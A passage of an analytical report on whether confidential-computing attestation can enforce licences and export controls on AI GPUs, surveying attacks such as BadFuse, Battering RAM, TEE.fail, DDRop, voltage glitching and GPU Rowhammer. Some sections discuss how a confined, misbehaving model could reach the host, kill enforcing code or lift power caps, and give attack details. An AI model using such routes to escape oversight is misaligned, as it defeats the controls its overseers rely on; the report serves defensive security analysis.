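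AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls this a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that modern firmware prevents. That is accurate for a server running modern firmware, but the operator chooses which firmware to install. AMD cannot stop a Milan processor from accepting the old version, because the flawed boot program is built into the chip and cannot be changed.

In the first versions of SEV, each chip signed reports with one permanent key, so an operator could reinstall old, vulnerable firmware, steal the key and forge reports for any version. AMD had already addressed this in SEV-SNP by using a different signing key for each firmware version. Because old firmware cannot sign as a newer version, MilanLaunchy alone should not deceive a careful issuer.

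Shen and Qin's second stage, BadFuse, removed that protection. Each chip derives all its versioned keys from a 256-bit secret called the root seed, which it stores in fuses. AMD had blocked software on the Secure Processor from reading these fuses after start-up, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this omission, and either one yields the root seed.

### Why a new version number does not help

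The versioned keys depend on a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each layer of firmware has a version number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip starts with the root seed at 255 and works down:

seed for version v − 1 = hash of the seed for version v

Version 24 therefore receives a seed that has been hashed 231 times, and version 20 receives one hashed 235 times. Firmware at version 24 can hash its seed four more times to get the seed for version 20, but firmware at version 20 cannot reverse the hashes to get the seed for version 24. The real scheme links several such chains, for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode.

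This arrangement lets an issuer recover from an ordinary firmware flaw. If attackers take over version 20 and steal its keys, AMD fixes the flaw in version 21 and the issuer rejects anything older, which makes the stolen keys useless. Someone with the root seed, however, can compute the signing key for every version, including unreleased ones, and can therefore forge a report that meets any minimum version the issuer sets.

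Suppose the operator of a Milan-based example server installs old firmware, extracts the seed, and then installs the latest firmware. When the issuer later sends its random number, the operator uses another computer to write a report containing the expected launch digest, the latest firmware versions and the operator's own public key. The operator signs the report with a key computed from the seed, and the signature verifies against AMD's certificate for that chip and version. The guest described in the report does not have to exist. The operator still needs reports from real GPUs, which it has.

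The issuer then encrypts a permission, or the key to a model, for the operator. It can't tell this server from an identical one that nobody has attacked, because the forged reports carry signatures as valid as those on the chip's genuine reports. Each chip has its own seed, so the operator must repeat the extraction for every chip it wants to impersonate. But copying a model might take only one extraction, because the model's key works on any machine.

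Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed. I find this reply weak because AMD designed the versioned keys to keep working after an attacker has taken over old firmware, and BadFuse defeats them in that situation.

The result applies to Milan, and the tests used one processor model, the EPYC 7413. Shen and Qin do not claim to have extracted a seed from Genoa or anything newer. They published working code, so others can now repeat the Milan attack.

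### What the defences cost

Updates are the easiest defence against the attacks on the guest. In July 2025, AMD released microcode for StackWarp that operators could load into a running server. When a fix needs new platform firmware, the server's manufacturer has to prepare it and the operator has to restart the machine, which interrupts any training run. AMD released its platform firmware against StackWarp for the EPYC 9004 series five months after the microcode.

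An issuer can enforce a microcode update by requiring a minimum version in attestation reports, but only once it knows which version to require. AMD published its StackWarp bulletin on 15 January 2026 and added the minimum values for attestation on 27 February. During those six weeks, an issuer relying on that bulletin alone would not have known which reports to reject. Strict minimums also shut out honest operators whose server makers are slow to release updates.

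Turning off SMT is a second defence against StackWarp. CISPA's announcement, *StackWarp* (2026), recommends doing this temporarily for guests that particularly need integrity. It halves the number of threads on the main processor and usually reduces how much work the processor can do. That may matter less on a server whose GPUs do most of the computing, although the main processor still has to encrypt the data it sends them. SEV-SNP also has a milder option that keeps a core's other thread idle while a protected guest runs, and records this in the attestation report. Zhang and colleagues could not test it because the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support it.

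Neither turning off SMT nor any later update fixes a stolen seed. AMD could withdraw an affected chip's certificates, or an issuer could add the chip to a list of chips it refuses. Either step requires knowing which chips are affected, but a chip keeps working normally after its owner secretly extracts the seed. An issuer that accepts the alternative signing key cannot keep such a list, because that key hides the chip's identity.

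The dependable answer is therefore to refuse the whole Milan generation. A Milan seed does not help an operator pass off a Milan chip as a newer one, because AMD certifies each generation separately. Honest owners of Milan servers would have to replace their host processors to keep using their GPUs under permission, and only Genoa would remain on NVIDIA's list for confidential containers. AMD announced in November 2026 that server makers were shipping machines with its sixth-generation EPYC processors, but an issuer would need NVIDIA to support them too.

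Fixing the design requires new chips. Shen and Qin suggest blocking writes to the seed's fuses after manufacture. They also consider deriving each signing key from the firmware's contents instead of its version number. Malicious firmware would then produce a key that nobody accepts, and new firmware could no longer sign as an older version.

The enforcing code can also be written to limit the damage from a successful attack. AMD's shadow stack, which keeps a protected copy of return addresses, turns some StackWarp attacks into crashes, though Zhang and colleagues note that it does not stop changes to data. I think it is better to give the enforcing code as little as possible to decide. If the issuer sends a new key for each hour of training data, an attacker who skips a check in one hour still does not get the key for the next. This works against CacheWarp, StackWarp and the interrupt attacks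 as long as the issuer can recognise its own code, which it can no longer do reliably once a seed is stolen.

### Which opponents can use these attacks

The host's operator can mount every attack described here, as can an owner who holds the hardware, because each attack requires control of the hypervisor, administrator rights on the host or the ability to replace firmware. An insider at AMD would have little need for these attacks, since AMD signs the genuine microcode and Secure Processor firmware. Someone other than the operator might manage the Milan attack by breaking into the BMC, which can write to the flash chip.

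A workload confined to its guest must escape to the host before it can change the processor's hidden settings, inject interrupts or load microcode. KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) describes one escape route, a flaw in Linux's hypervisor that let a guest on an AMD server reach the host's memory if the operator had allowed guests to run their own hypervisors. Fixed kernels existed by 21 November, but Debian's stable releases still lacked them. The operator of the example server could close that route by not allowing guests to run hypervisors.

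A guest may also be able to read the host's secrets without taking it over. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025) reports that an ETH Zurich team, working from a single virtual machine, stole data that only the server's administrator should see. Processors up to Zen 5 were vulnerable. If the data included an administrator's password, a misbehaving model might be able to log in to the host. With the operator's powers, it could use any of these attacks on the enforcing code, or start another guest that doesn't run that code.

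## Attacks with physical access

Most software attacks on the enforcing code depend on flaws that AMD fixes once it learns of them, but an owner who opens the server's case can exploit weaknesses that AMD has said it will not fix. Intel also excludes physical attacks from its security guarantees for SGX and TDX.

This exclusion leaves out the main adversary in licensing and export enforcement, the server's owner. A company that has smuggled a server across a border can work on it in its own building for months without inspection. If SEV-SNP cannot withstand such an owner, whoever issues permissions cannot trust attestation reports from an unguarded server, even one with the latest firmware.

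### Two gaps in memory encryption

An owner who probes the wires between the processor and the memory chips sees only ciphertext, the encrypted form of a guest's data, but this is still useful to an attacker.

SEV-SNP's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same physical address always produces the same ciphertext under a given guest's key. Suppose the enforcing code stores either "valid" or "expired" at one address. The server's owner cannot decrypt either word, but will see only two ciphertexts there and can work out which is which from what the server does next. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls deterministic encryption a major root cause of the physical attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025.

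The processor also cannot check that the data it reads is fresh, meaning the last value written. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If the owner records the ciphertext of a valid permission and puts it back after the permission is cancelled, the processor decrypts it without error.

The Reverse Map Table (RMP) does not prevent this, because it governs which software may use an address, not what the memory chips return.

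### Memory that appears at two addresses

BadRAM, a 2024 attack, used an altered memory module. Each module has a small chip that stores its size, and the researchers changed this record so that the module seemed larger than it was. The extra addresses pointed to memory that was already in use. The RMP could then list a guest as the owner of one address and the hypervisor as the owner of another, although both pointed to the same memory cells. David Oswald, one of the researchers, told The Record that AMD's whole design assumed no such duplicates existed.

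Researchers used less than $10 of equipment to fake attestation reports and put back doors into SEV-protected guests, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. Intel's SGX and TDX already had a defence against the attack, which Wilke's doctoral thesis at the University of Lübeck attributes to a check for duplicate addresses that they perform at start-up.

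AMD accepted BadRAM as a vulnerability, rated its severity 5.3 out of 10 and added a start-up check. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* says that an attacker with administrator access can carry out the attack without opening the case if the memory module does not comply with the relevant standard.

Battering RAM, published by an overlapping team in 2025, defeats the start-up check. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. According to The Hacker News (2025), the board behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses when the attacker flips a switch. The board costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the team works.

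The attackers could read any protected memory in plaintext on Intel's SGX, and they broke attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. SecurityWeek notes that the SEV-SNP attack worked on fully patched systems. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, explains that the researchers recorded the encrypted launch digest of a legitimate guest and replayed it while starting an altered one. The Secure Processor then signed a report that described the altered guest as the legitimate one. Such a report would deceive a licensor, as would the attacks on the chip's internal network, but this time AMD planned no fix.

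Battering RAM works only with DDR4 memory. EPYC Milan uses DDR4 and Genoa uses the newer DDR5, so the attack is another reason for an issuer to refuse Milan servers.

### Stealing keys by listening

Two further attacks, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observe the memory bus. WireTap targeted SGX on DDR4 in September 2025. According to Intel, the team built a dictionary that matched ciphertexts to their plaintexts. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5 a month later. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing the bus at about $170,000. They built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

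TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system kernel, which a hostile operator already has. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, calls it a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, estimates that it takes about 15 minutes. The difference hardly matters to an owner who has physical possession of the server.

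The theft works even against constant-time programs, the kind that AMD recommends as protection from side channels. In a common signature method, ECDSA, the program picks a new secret number k for every signature. It processes k a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects an entry from a table. Someone who recognises the ciphertext of the selected entry learns those bits. If the program takes four bits at a time, a 256-bit k requires 64 selections from 16 entries. Once k is known, the private key d follows from the signature's two public numbers, r and s, and the hash h of the signed message:

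d = (s × k − h) / r

where the arithmetic is modulo a fixed public number. One signature can therefore be enough.

Chuang and colleagues attacked an Intel machine that had Intel's highest trust status and extracted a key that certifies the machine's attestation keys. They could then sign reports for SGX and TDX guests that did not exist.

The result on AMD was narrower. On a Zen 5 server with ciphertext hiding turned on, the team extracted signing keys from a program inside a guest, but they do not report extracting the chip's own attestation key. The likely reason is that, as Sakurai notes, AMD's Secure Processor derives its signing key inside the chip, whereas SGX and TDX hold theirs in main memory, where a probe can expose them.

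A guest's own keys are still valuable. The operator of the example server could let the correct enforcing code start and pass attestation, then steal its signing key. If the issuer relied on signed records of how the GPUs were used, the operator could forge them.

### A GPU report borrowed from another computer

SecurityWeek reported that keys stolen through TEE.fail could also compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. In the attack, Chuang and colleagues took a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer and presented it as their own. They did not break a GPU or extract an NVIDIA key.

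This worked because NVIDIA's protection depends on a TEE in the main processor, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains. A remote verifier relies on the measured code in the guest to request a report from the GPU that is actually attached. If the guest's own report is forged, the guest may be running any code, including a program that forwards a report from someone else's GPU. The team tested this with dstack, a tool from Phala Network for running applications in TDX guests. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running without any TEE protection.

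An operator could therefore keep one set of GPUs in confidential mode to satisfy the issuer and do the real work on others. The issuer could compare the GPUs' permanent identities and notice if an operator used the same ones to vouch for several servers, but a smuggler who used each set only once would avoid that. The test used a forged Intel report, but a forged AMD report like the one Battering RAM produced would probably work as well.

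### Writes that disappear

DDR5's redesigned commands make Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop, disclosed in September 2026, instead makes the memory module discard chosen writes. Its interposer also hides the loss from the processor, which later reads the old contents as current.

De Meulemeester and colleagues, who have published the designs, list parts costing $159 for each board, not counting assembly or research. The board takes minutes to install, and the rest of the attack runs in software. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the attack runs at the full speed of DDR5, whereas TEE.fail had to slow the memory down, which made that attack easier to notice.

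On TDX, the team used dropped writes to take control of the tables that determine which memory a guest can reach. They turned on debugging for a victim guest, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and forged the launch measurement of a guest they controlled. An optional Intel mode with stronger integrity checks prevents the debugging attack but not the forgery.

SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on SEV-SNP as more limited, and De Meulemeester and colleagues claim forged attestation only for TDX. But even a lost write could restore a cancelled permission, as with Staleus. AMD could patch Staleus because the fault lay in a setting, whereas DDRop exploits the lack of a check that was never part of the memory encryption.

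| Attack | Memory and cost | Result on SEV-SNP | Result on Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Altered module, under $10 | Forged attestation and back doors, until AMD's fix | A start-up check prevents it |
| Battering RAM | DDR4, about $50 | Forged attestation on patched systems | Plain access to SGX memory |
| WireTap | DDR4, under $1,000 | Not a target | Stolen SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5, under $1,000 | Signing keys stolen from a guest | Stolen key that can certify false SGX and TDX reports |
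| DDRop | DDR5, $159 in parts | Lost writes, with a more limited effect | Debugging turned on and attestation forged on TDX |

### Making the Secure Processor skip a check

A voltage glitch is a very brief drop in the supply voltage. It can corrupt a calculation, as low voltage did in *PMFault*, but an attacker gains more by corrupting the check that determines which firmware a secure processor accepts.

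*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren et al., 2021) describes a voltage glitch attack on the AMD Secure Processor in Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 server chips. The processor's permanent boot program verifies AMD's public key, then uses that key to verify the firmware. The glitch made the boot program accept the attackers' key instead, so it also accepted firmware they had signed.

The equipment cost about $42. After some initial tuning for each processor, it worked unattended, restarting the machine after every failure and making about 1,100 attempts an hour. Even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the average wait would be

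10,000 / 1,100 ≈ 9 hours

Custom firmware could then decrypt any guest on the machine. The attackers also extracted the secrets from which the chip's signing keys are derived, so they could derive a valid key for every firmware version. BadFuse later obtained the equivalent secret on Milan using only software. An attacker needs physical access to only one chip to use such keys to deceive the owners of guests elsewhere. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement.

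Later work exploited the same weakness in other products. In *faulTPM* (2023), Jacob, Werling and colleagues glitched the Secure Processor to extract the secrets of its firmware Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This exposed disks whose encryption relied on the TPM alone.

The closest precedent for defeating a hardware licence is an attack on Tesla's AMD-based infotainment computer, which three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and the independent researcher Oleg Drokin presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2023. Tesla installed heated rear seats in some cars but charged extra to turn them on. The researchers glitched the computer's Secure Processor at start-up, gained root access and turned the seats on without paying. They also extracted the key that identifies the car to Tesla's internal network. Tesla could not remove the underlying flaw with a software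 update.

Like a GPU licensing scheme, Tesla's lock let the manufacturer decide which functions of a sold product would work, relied on secure boot, and had to withstand attacks by the product's owner. The demonstration does not show how many owners would attempt the attack. Each car needed skilled work on its circuit board, which is much easier to justify for a rack of restricted GPUs than for a heated seat. The demonstration is also not direct evidence about NVIDIA's firmware, which may resist glitches better.

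Shen and Qin judge that attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection. But on AMD's processors, successful fault injection gives the attacker more, because it exposes the signing secrets, which memory attacks have not done so far.

### The manufacturers' position and the replies

Intel says its server memory encryption offers limited confidentiality, and no protection of integrity or freshness, against someone with physical access. It published this limit in 2021 and therefore declined to list the WireTap or Battering RAM attacks as vulnerabilities. It advises anyone who relies on a machine to find out how well it is physically protected.

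Critics reply that customers buy these products to avoid trusting the operator. Buhren and Krachenfels quote an early description of SEV in which AMD promised to protect a guest's data even from a malicious administrator at a cloud data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery or a legal order. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that admit any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it is.

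The manufacturers' position is defensible because they stated the limit before the attacks appeared, but it still leaves a licensor without a promise it needs.

Those blockchain networks are also the closest existing test of licensing by remote attestation, because they release secrets to machines owned by strangers. According to the Ritual engineer's review, the WireTap researchers used a forged attestation report to join one network's test system and received the secret shared by its members. They recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines. The review found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them.

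### A guarded hall and a smuggled server

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control. An attacker would have to bring in an interposer, fit it to a working server and later retrieve the data, all around colleagues who might report it. These obstacles make an attack that costs $1,000 on a bench risky and expensive in such a data centre.

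The guards protect the machines from everyone except the operator, which can send in its own technician if it is the opponent. A government can also compel an operator to cooperate. According to the review, the US issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and these can carry a gag order. In an agreement between rival states, each would have reason to distrust a data hall guarded by the other.

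Nobody restricts access to a smuggled server. Scale is not much of an obstacle either. A smuggler with 10,000 GPUs in eight-GPU machines has 1,250 servers. If fitting an interposer to each takes 15 minutes, the whole job takes

1,250 × 15 minutes ≈ 313 hours

or about eight working weeks for one technician. One DDRop device per server would cost about $199,000 in parts, which is little compared with the price of the GPUs. Petrie's doubt that physical attacks could scale therefore looks weaker for the host processor than for the accelerator itself.

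A tamper-evident enclosure can give a single server some of the protection of a guarded data hall. An attacker has to insert an interposer between a memory module and its slot, and the 2021 glitching attack required soldering wires to the motherboard, so a seal around the board and its memory would show that someone had opened the enclosure.

A seal does not protect a key that the owner has already stolen, and a module altered before delivery would be sealed inside the enclosure. Replacing a failed memory module would require opening the enclosure, so an inspector would have to attend or reseal it afterwards. Petrie and Aarne want such hardware to allow for maintenance, fit existing cooling systems and rarely raise false alarms. Their rough guess is that buyers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, or 5% if regulation required it. If the owner does not fear discovery,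 the enclosure must disable the hardware when opened, as FlexHEG's is meant to do.

### Vouching for a machine

An SEV-SNP attestation report shows that the processor is genuine but not who has custody of it. According to the Ritual engineer's review, Google signs no statement that an SEV-SNP or TDX machine is in one of its data centres. Anyone can download Google's guest firmware, and the engineer writes that with TDX, the attestation from a machine running it in a basement looks exactly like one from Google.

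TEE Anchor, which Sakurai proposed in September 2026, adds a check that a particular organisation manages the processor. The organisation reads the permanent identity of each processor it manages from a verified report and signs a certificate for it. A verifier first checks the ordinary attestation, then confirms that the processor in the report matches the one in the certificate. A report relayed from another machine fails this comparison. So does one signed with a key stolen from another chip, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its own chip. The organisation can withdraw a certificate when it sells a machine. In Sakurai's prototype, each operation took less than 10 milliseconds.

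AMD's alternative signing key hides a chip's identity but shows which registered cloud provider an attestation report came from. Sakurai notes that AMD appears to reserve this key for cloud providers. Intel's equivalent, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is open to any owner but covers only Intel's processors. Proof of Cloud, a project backed by several blockchain companies, instead sends people to check machines in person, which is hard to do for large numbers of processors.

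All of these depend on the honesty of whoever vouches for the hardware. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, so a certificate from the operator gives little assurance when the operator is the suspect. For export enforcement, an inspectorate could instead visit the site, seal the servers and sign the certificates. The issuer would then send permissions and model keys only to listed processors. A smuggled server would receive neither, but could still run other work.

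A single weak site can undermine such a list. According to the review, each additional operator who holds a secret is another place it can leak. If a model's key goes to 1,000 approved servers, a thief needs to compromise only one of them to steal it.

### Memory encryption that notices old data

Each defence that manufacturers have added so far stops one route of attack. AMD's start-up check catches a memory module that misreports its size, but it misses an interposer that is activated once the server is running. Ciphertext hiding prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory through software, though a probe on the memory bus can still capture it. Intel's stronger integrity mode protects against redirected addresses, but an attacker using DDRop could still forge the attestation of their own guest.

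A more complete fix would make the encryption change with every write and let the processor recognise old data. One way is to keep a counter for each block of memory, include it in the encryption, and protect the counters from being rolled back. Reading and updating the counters adds memory traffic. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied its encryption with every write, but Chuang and colleagues report that it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The server version supports up to a terabyte. Intel has since discontinued the older design, partly for performance reasons, according to Sakurai.

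Intel has said that it cannot make this change through microcode on current processors, so it would require new chips. The mitigations AMD lists for the EPYC 9006 may or may not include such a change. Better memory encryption would not prevent voltage glitching. To resist glitching, the Secure Processor needs to detect abnormal voltages or repeat its checks so that one brief fault cannot defeat them.

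## Attacks on the accelerator's own firmware and memory

Better memory encryption and a hardened Secure Processor would protect the code that sends commands to an accelerator, but not the accelerator's own controllers, which execute those commands. If an attacker has replaced the controllers' firmware, the GPU could report that it has stopped while it keeps computing. An ordinary program running on the GPU can also corrupt the GPU's memory without any special access to the host.

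### The controller that GPU protection left out

*MOLE* (Lu, Deng et al., 2025) describes an attack on TEEs that researchers designed for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. NVIDIA's H100 relies on a whole confidential virtual machine, so a lot of code must be trustworthy. By contrast, the Mali designs, such as StrongBox and CAGE, protect only the parts that handle sensitive data. The untrusted driver can read only encrypted data, and the hardware blocks the operating system from accessing the data after decryption.

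These designs treated the GPU as a single trusted component, but a Mali GPU contains a small controller that schedules work and allocates resources. The operating system supplies the controller's firmware when the GPU starts. Lu and colleagues altered that firmware and found that nothing verified it. They also found that the controller could write to memory the TEE was supposed to protect. The altered firmware waited for the TEE to decrypt the data and then read it directly.

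Hasan (2025), in *FAARM*, puts the rate of theft at over 40 megabytes a second. A language model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes and would leak in

16,000 MB / 40 MB per second = 400 seconds

or under seven minutes. The firmware could also change results, for instance by making a classifier give wrong answers while the device seemed to work normally. The attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel, but these TEEs were meant to withstand exactly that.

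Lu and colleagues did not test stop orders. However, the controller they took over schedules the GPU's work, so enforcement code that relied on it would also depend on whoever last supplied its firmware.

### Signed firmware for Mali

Hasan's remedy, FAARM, uses the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, to check the firmware. The monitor verifies the manufacturer's signature, rejects old versions and writes the firmware into the controller's memory. It then locks that memory so that the operating system cannot swap the firmware after the check. Verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average, or 1.56 milliseconds with the locking, while a typical GPU start-up takes more than 100 milliseconds. The prototype blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 attempts to load an old version.

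These results come from a simulation in Google Colab, an online programming service, where an ordinary file stood in for the protected version counter. They show that the cryptography takes little computation, but not how a real Mali chip would behave. The published procedure also has an error: it accepts only a version number higher than the last one it accepted, so a GPU that reloads its firmware at every start would reject its current firmware the second time. A working product would have to accept an equal version too.

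Lu and colleagues raise a harder problem, the amount of code. They count about 60,000 lines related to the firmware, compared with 5,000 for a lighter TEE on Mali GPUs. A twelvefold difference undercuts the reason for building a small TEE, although Wang and Oswald caution against comparing the security of two designs by size alone. FAARM keeps the firmware out of the secure monitor, but the firmware still controls the GPU, so by Anderson's reasoning it remains part of the security mechanism whether or not it is signed.

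Few outsiders can check that code, because it is closed source. Arm gives it to device makers under confidentiality agreements, and they pass it on to developers. Some device makers post it publicly on GitHub, which Lu and colleagues warn could expose developers to fake copies.

### What a signature cannot fix

Simply replacing the firmware, as in MOLE, should not work on the example server, because NVIDIA's GPUs check firmware signatures at startup. AMD publishes documentation for the controller that schedules work on its GPUs but, according to Lu and colleagues, does not allow modified firmware to run on it either.

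A signature identifies who released the firmware, but genuine firmware can still contain mistakes. For example, a flaw in the genuine boot program of AMD's Secure Processor made the MilanLaunchy attack possible. If a malformed command let an attacker take over a GPU controller while it was running, attestation might not reveal the takeover, because the measurements describe the firmware that the GPU loaded. NVIDIA has released few details about its GPU controllers, which makes similar mistakes harder for outsiders to find.

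Older firmware releases still carry valid signatures. The guest's driver supplies the firmware for the GPU's main management controller, so a workload that had taken over the guest could try to load an older release with a known flaw. Raising the minimum allowed version would block this, but it would also prevent honest owners from reverting to an earlier release when an update causes problems.

The last weakness is the signing key. Hasan assumes that manufacturers keep their keys in offline hardware and never lose them. A thief with such a key could sign malicious firmware and give it any version number. A very high number would make the device's version check reject the manufacturer's later repairs. If the chip holds the matching public key in permanent memory, one of the options Hasan allows, the manufacturer could not replace that key.

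### Flipping bits in GPU memory

These firmware checks don't protect against Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips. Such chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row often enough, charge leaks from the neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. This lets the program change data that it has no permission to access. The chip regularly refreshes every row to restore the charge, so the attacker has to flip the bits between refreshes.

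In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated Rowhammer on an NVIDIA GPU, the RTX A6000 workstation card. Researchers had known of the attack on ordinary computer memory for over a decade, but GPUs had seemed harder targets because they refresh their memory more often and may have undocumented defences. A single flipped bit cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 1%, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack*.

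*GPUHammer* damaged data more or less blindly. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how an overlapping team at the University of Toronto later took control of the GPU. A GPU stores its page tables, which record the memory each program may use, in its own memory. The attackers flipped a bit in one of their program's page-table entries so that it pointed to another page table. Their program could then edit its own permissions and reach everything in the GPU's memory.

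On an A6000, they used this access to steal another program's cryptographic keys and a language model's weights. They also reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80% to zero by changing one instruction in NVIDIA's math library. An inspector who checked only the model's weights would not have found that change.

### From the GPU to the operating system

The IOMMU should keep an attacker-controlled GPU out of most of the host's memory. Two other Rowhammer attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, reached the host's memory only when the IOMMU was off. It is off by default, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

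GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU enabled. NVIDIA's driver runs inside the operating system's kernel and exchanges messages with the GPU through shared buffers, so the IOMMU has to let the GPU write to them. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver used a value from the GPU without checking it. By falsifying one such value, they made the driver write beyond the memory set aside for the message, which they used to gain root access. The IOMMU worked as designed, but it only restricts where a device can write and does not check the contents.

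The whole attack took less than 20 seconds, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*. The step from the GPU to the kernel worked on driver versions 545 to 580. The team had found no real bit flips on an L4 server GPU, so they simulated them, and the step worked there too. The driver flaws are therefore a danger on any GPU that an attacker can take over by other means.

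Google paid the team $600 for its report. In *GPUBreach*, heise online notes that rewards for serious flaws in Google's Chrome browser go up to $43,000 and infers that Google did not consider the danger especially high.

Other features of GPU drivers have also enabled attacks. *GHost in the Shell*, by Roh, Choi and colleagues, attacks host memory through an address space that recent Linux kernels and NVIDIA drivers share with GPU programs. *PhantomMap* exploits weaknesses in how the driver for Arm's Mali GPUs maps memory, and includes 15 working attacks built on published flaws.

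### Getting past error correction

NVIDIA's main advice after *GPUHammer* was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits alongside the data. On the cards in these studies, ECC can repair one flipped bit in a 16-byte block and detect two. It uses 6.25% of the memory and slows the GPU by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

ECC stopped the earlier attacks because they flipped so few bits that two rarely fell in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame that protection by concentrating the attack more heavily on the rows next to the target. With ECC off, it produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in *GPUHammer*. With ECC on, tests on four sections of the card's memory produced 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one triple flip that the GPU treated as a single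 flip and "repaired" into another wrong value without warning.

A detected error ends every program on these cards, and the GPU then needs a reset. Lin and colleagues caused about one such crash an hour. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, the share of time lost is

0.3 / (1 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

A crash can stop other people's work, though it does not help a workload escape. It also resets the GPU, so the enforcing code may have to set the power limits again.

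An attacker could also exploit the detected errors, because programs could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped. With the IOMMU off, the team needed less than one millisecond of that time to gain root on the host. The triple flip was worse because it caused no crash. The team combined it with the method from GPUBreach and gained root with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

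That last result depends on a single suitable error on one card. Finding usable errors without crashing the GPU took about four days, and the attack itself then took under two minutes. A workload that has the GPU for a month-long training run would have enough time for both.

NVIDIA issued new guidance on 21 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026). The guidance, as summarised by OSG (2026), a network of research computing providers, recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring for memory errors, and using data-centre products where security matters most. NVIDIA believes a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. That is true of the attacks that need the IOMMU off, but seems too optimistic about the triple flip unless the driver also starts checking what the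 GPU sends it.

### Which GPUs have failed the tests

All the confirmed cards are workstation models from NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020, and all use GDDR6 memory.

| GPU | Memory | Bit flips in the Toronto tests |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 | GDDR6 | About 73,000 to 378,000 per gigabyte with ECC off |
| A10 and RTX 3080 laptop version | GDDR6 | None |
| L4, L40 and RTX Ada workstation cards | GDDR6 | None |
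| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | None |
| A30 and A100 | HBM, the stacked memory used in most data-centre AI chips | None |

The B200s on the example server use a newer form of HBM, so there is no direct evidence that a workload could flip bits in them. The negative results are only mildly reassuring, though. The number of flips on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in a year because the attackers improved their method, and the cards that passed may differ mainly in which defences an attacker has to defeat. It is also hard to test many chips because GPU memory is soldered in place, according to GPUHammer's website. NVIDIA has listed the Hopper and Blackwell generations among those that Rowhammer may affect.

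The Next Web relays a report that the takeover can still work on the A100. *GPUThor* claims only that the A100's error correction could not stop a triple flip if someone produced one, but its tests on the A100 found no flips of any kind.

### Confining a model that can program the GPU

These attacks matter for isolation because the workload can carry them out itself, without root access or the operator's help. It only needs permission to run its own programs on the GPU, which is why many customers rent one.

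A successful attack would probably gain less access on the example server than it did in the experiments, because the example server runs NVIDIA's driver in the guest instead of on the host. Exploiting the driver would give the workload root in the guest, and the workload would need a second flaw, perhaps in the hypervisor, to reach the host. But root in the guest is enough to lift a power cap or kill enforcing code that runs beside the workload. A monitor at SEV-SNP's highest privilege level would be safer, because the GPU can write only to pages that the guest has shared, and the monitor's pages are private.

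NVIDIA's confidential mode, which confines the GPU's compute engines to protected memory, may obstruct the GPUBreach attack's step from the GPU to the driver. It would not stop bits from flipping inside the GPU. GPUBreach lists the mode's effect on the attack as unknown.

If the GPU's firmware kept an operating licence's remaining allowance in ordinary GPU memory, a program with access to all of that memory might also be able to increase the allowance. The signature check at start-up would not detect this, because it runs before the change is made. Designers should therefore keep the allowance, and the firmware that reads it, in storage on the GPU chip.

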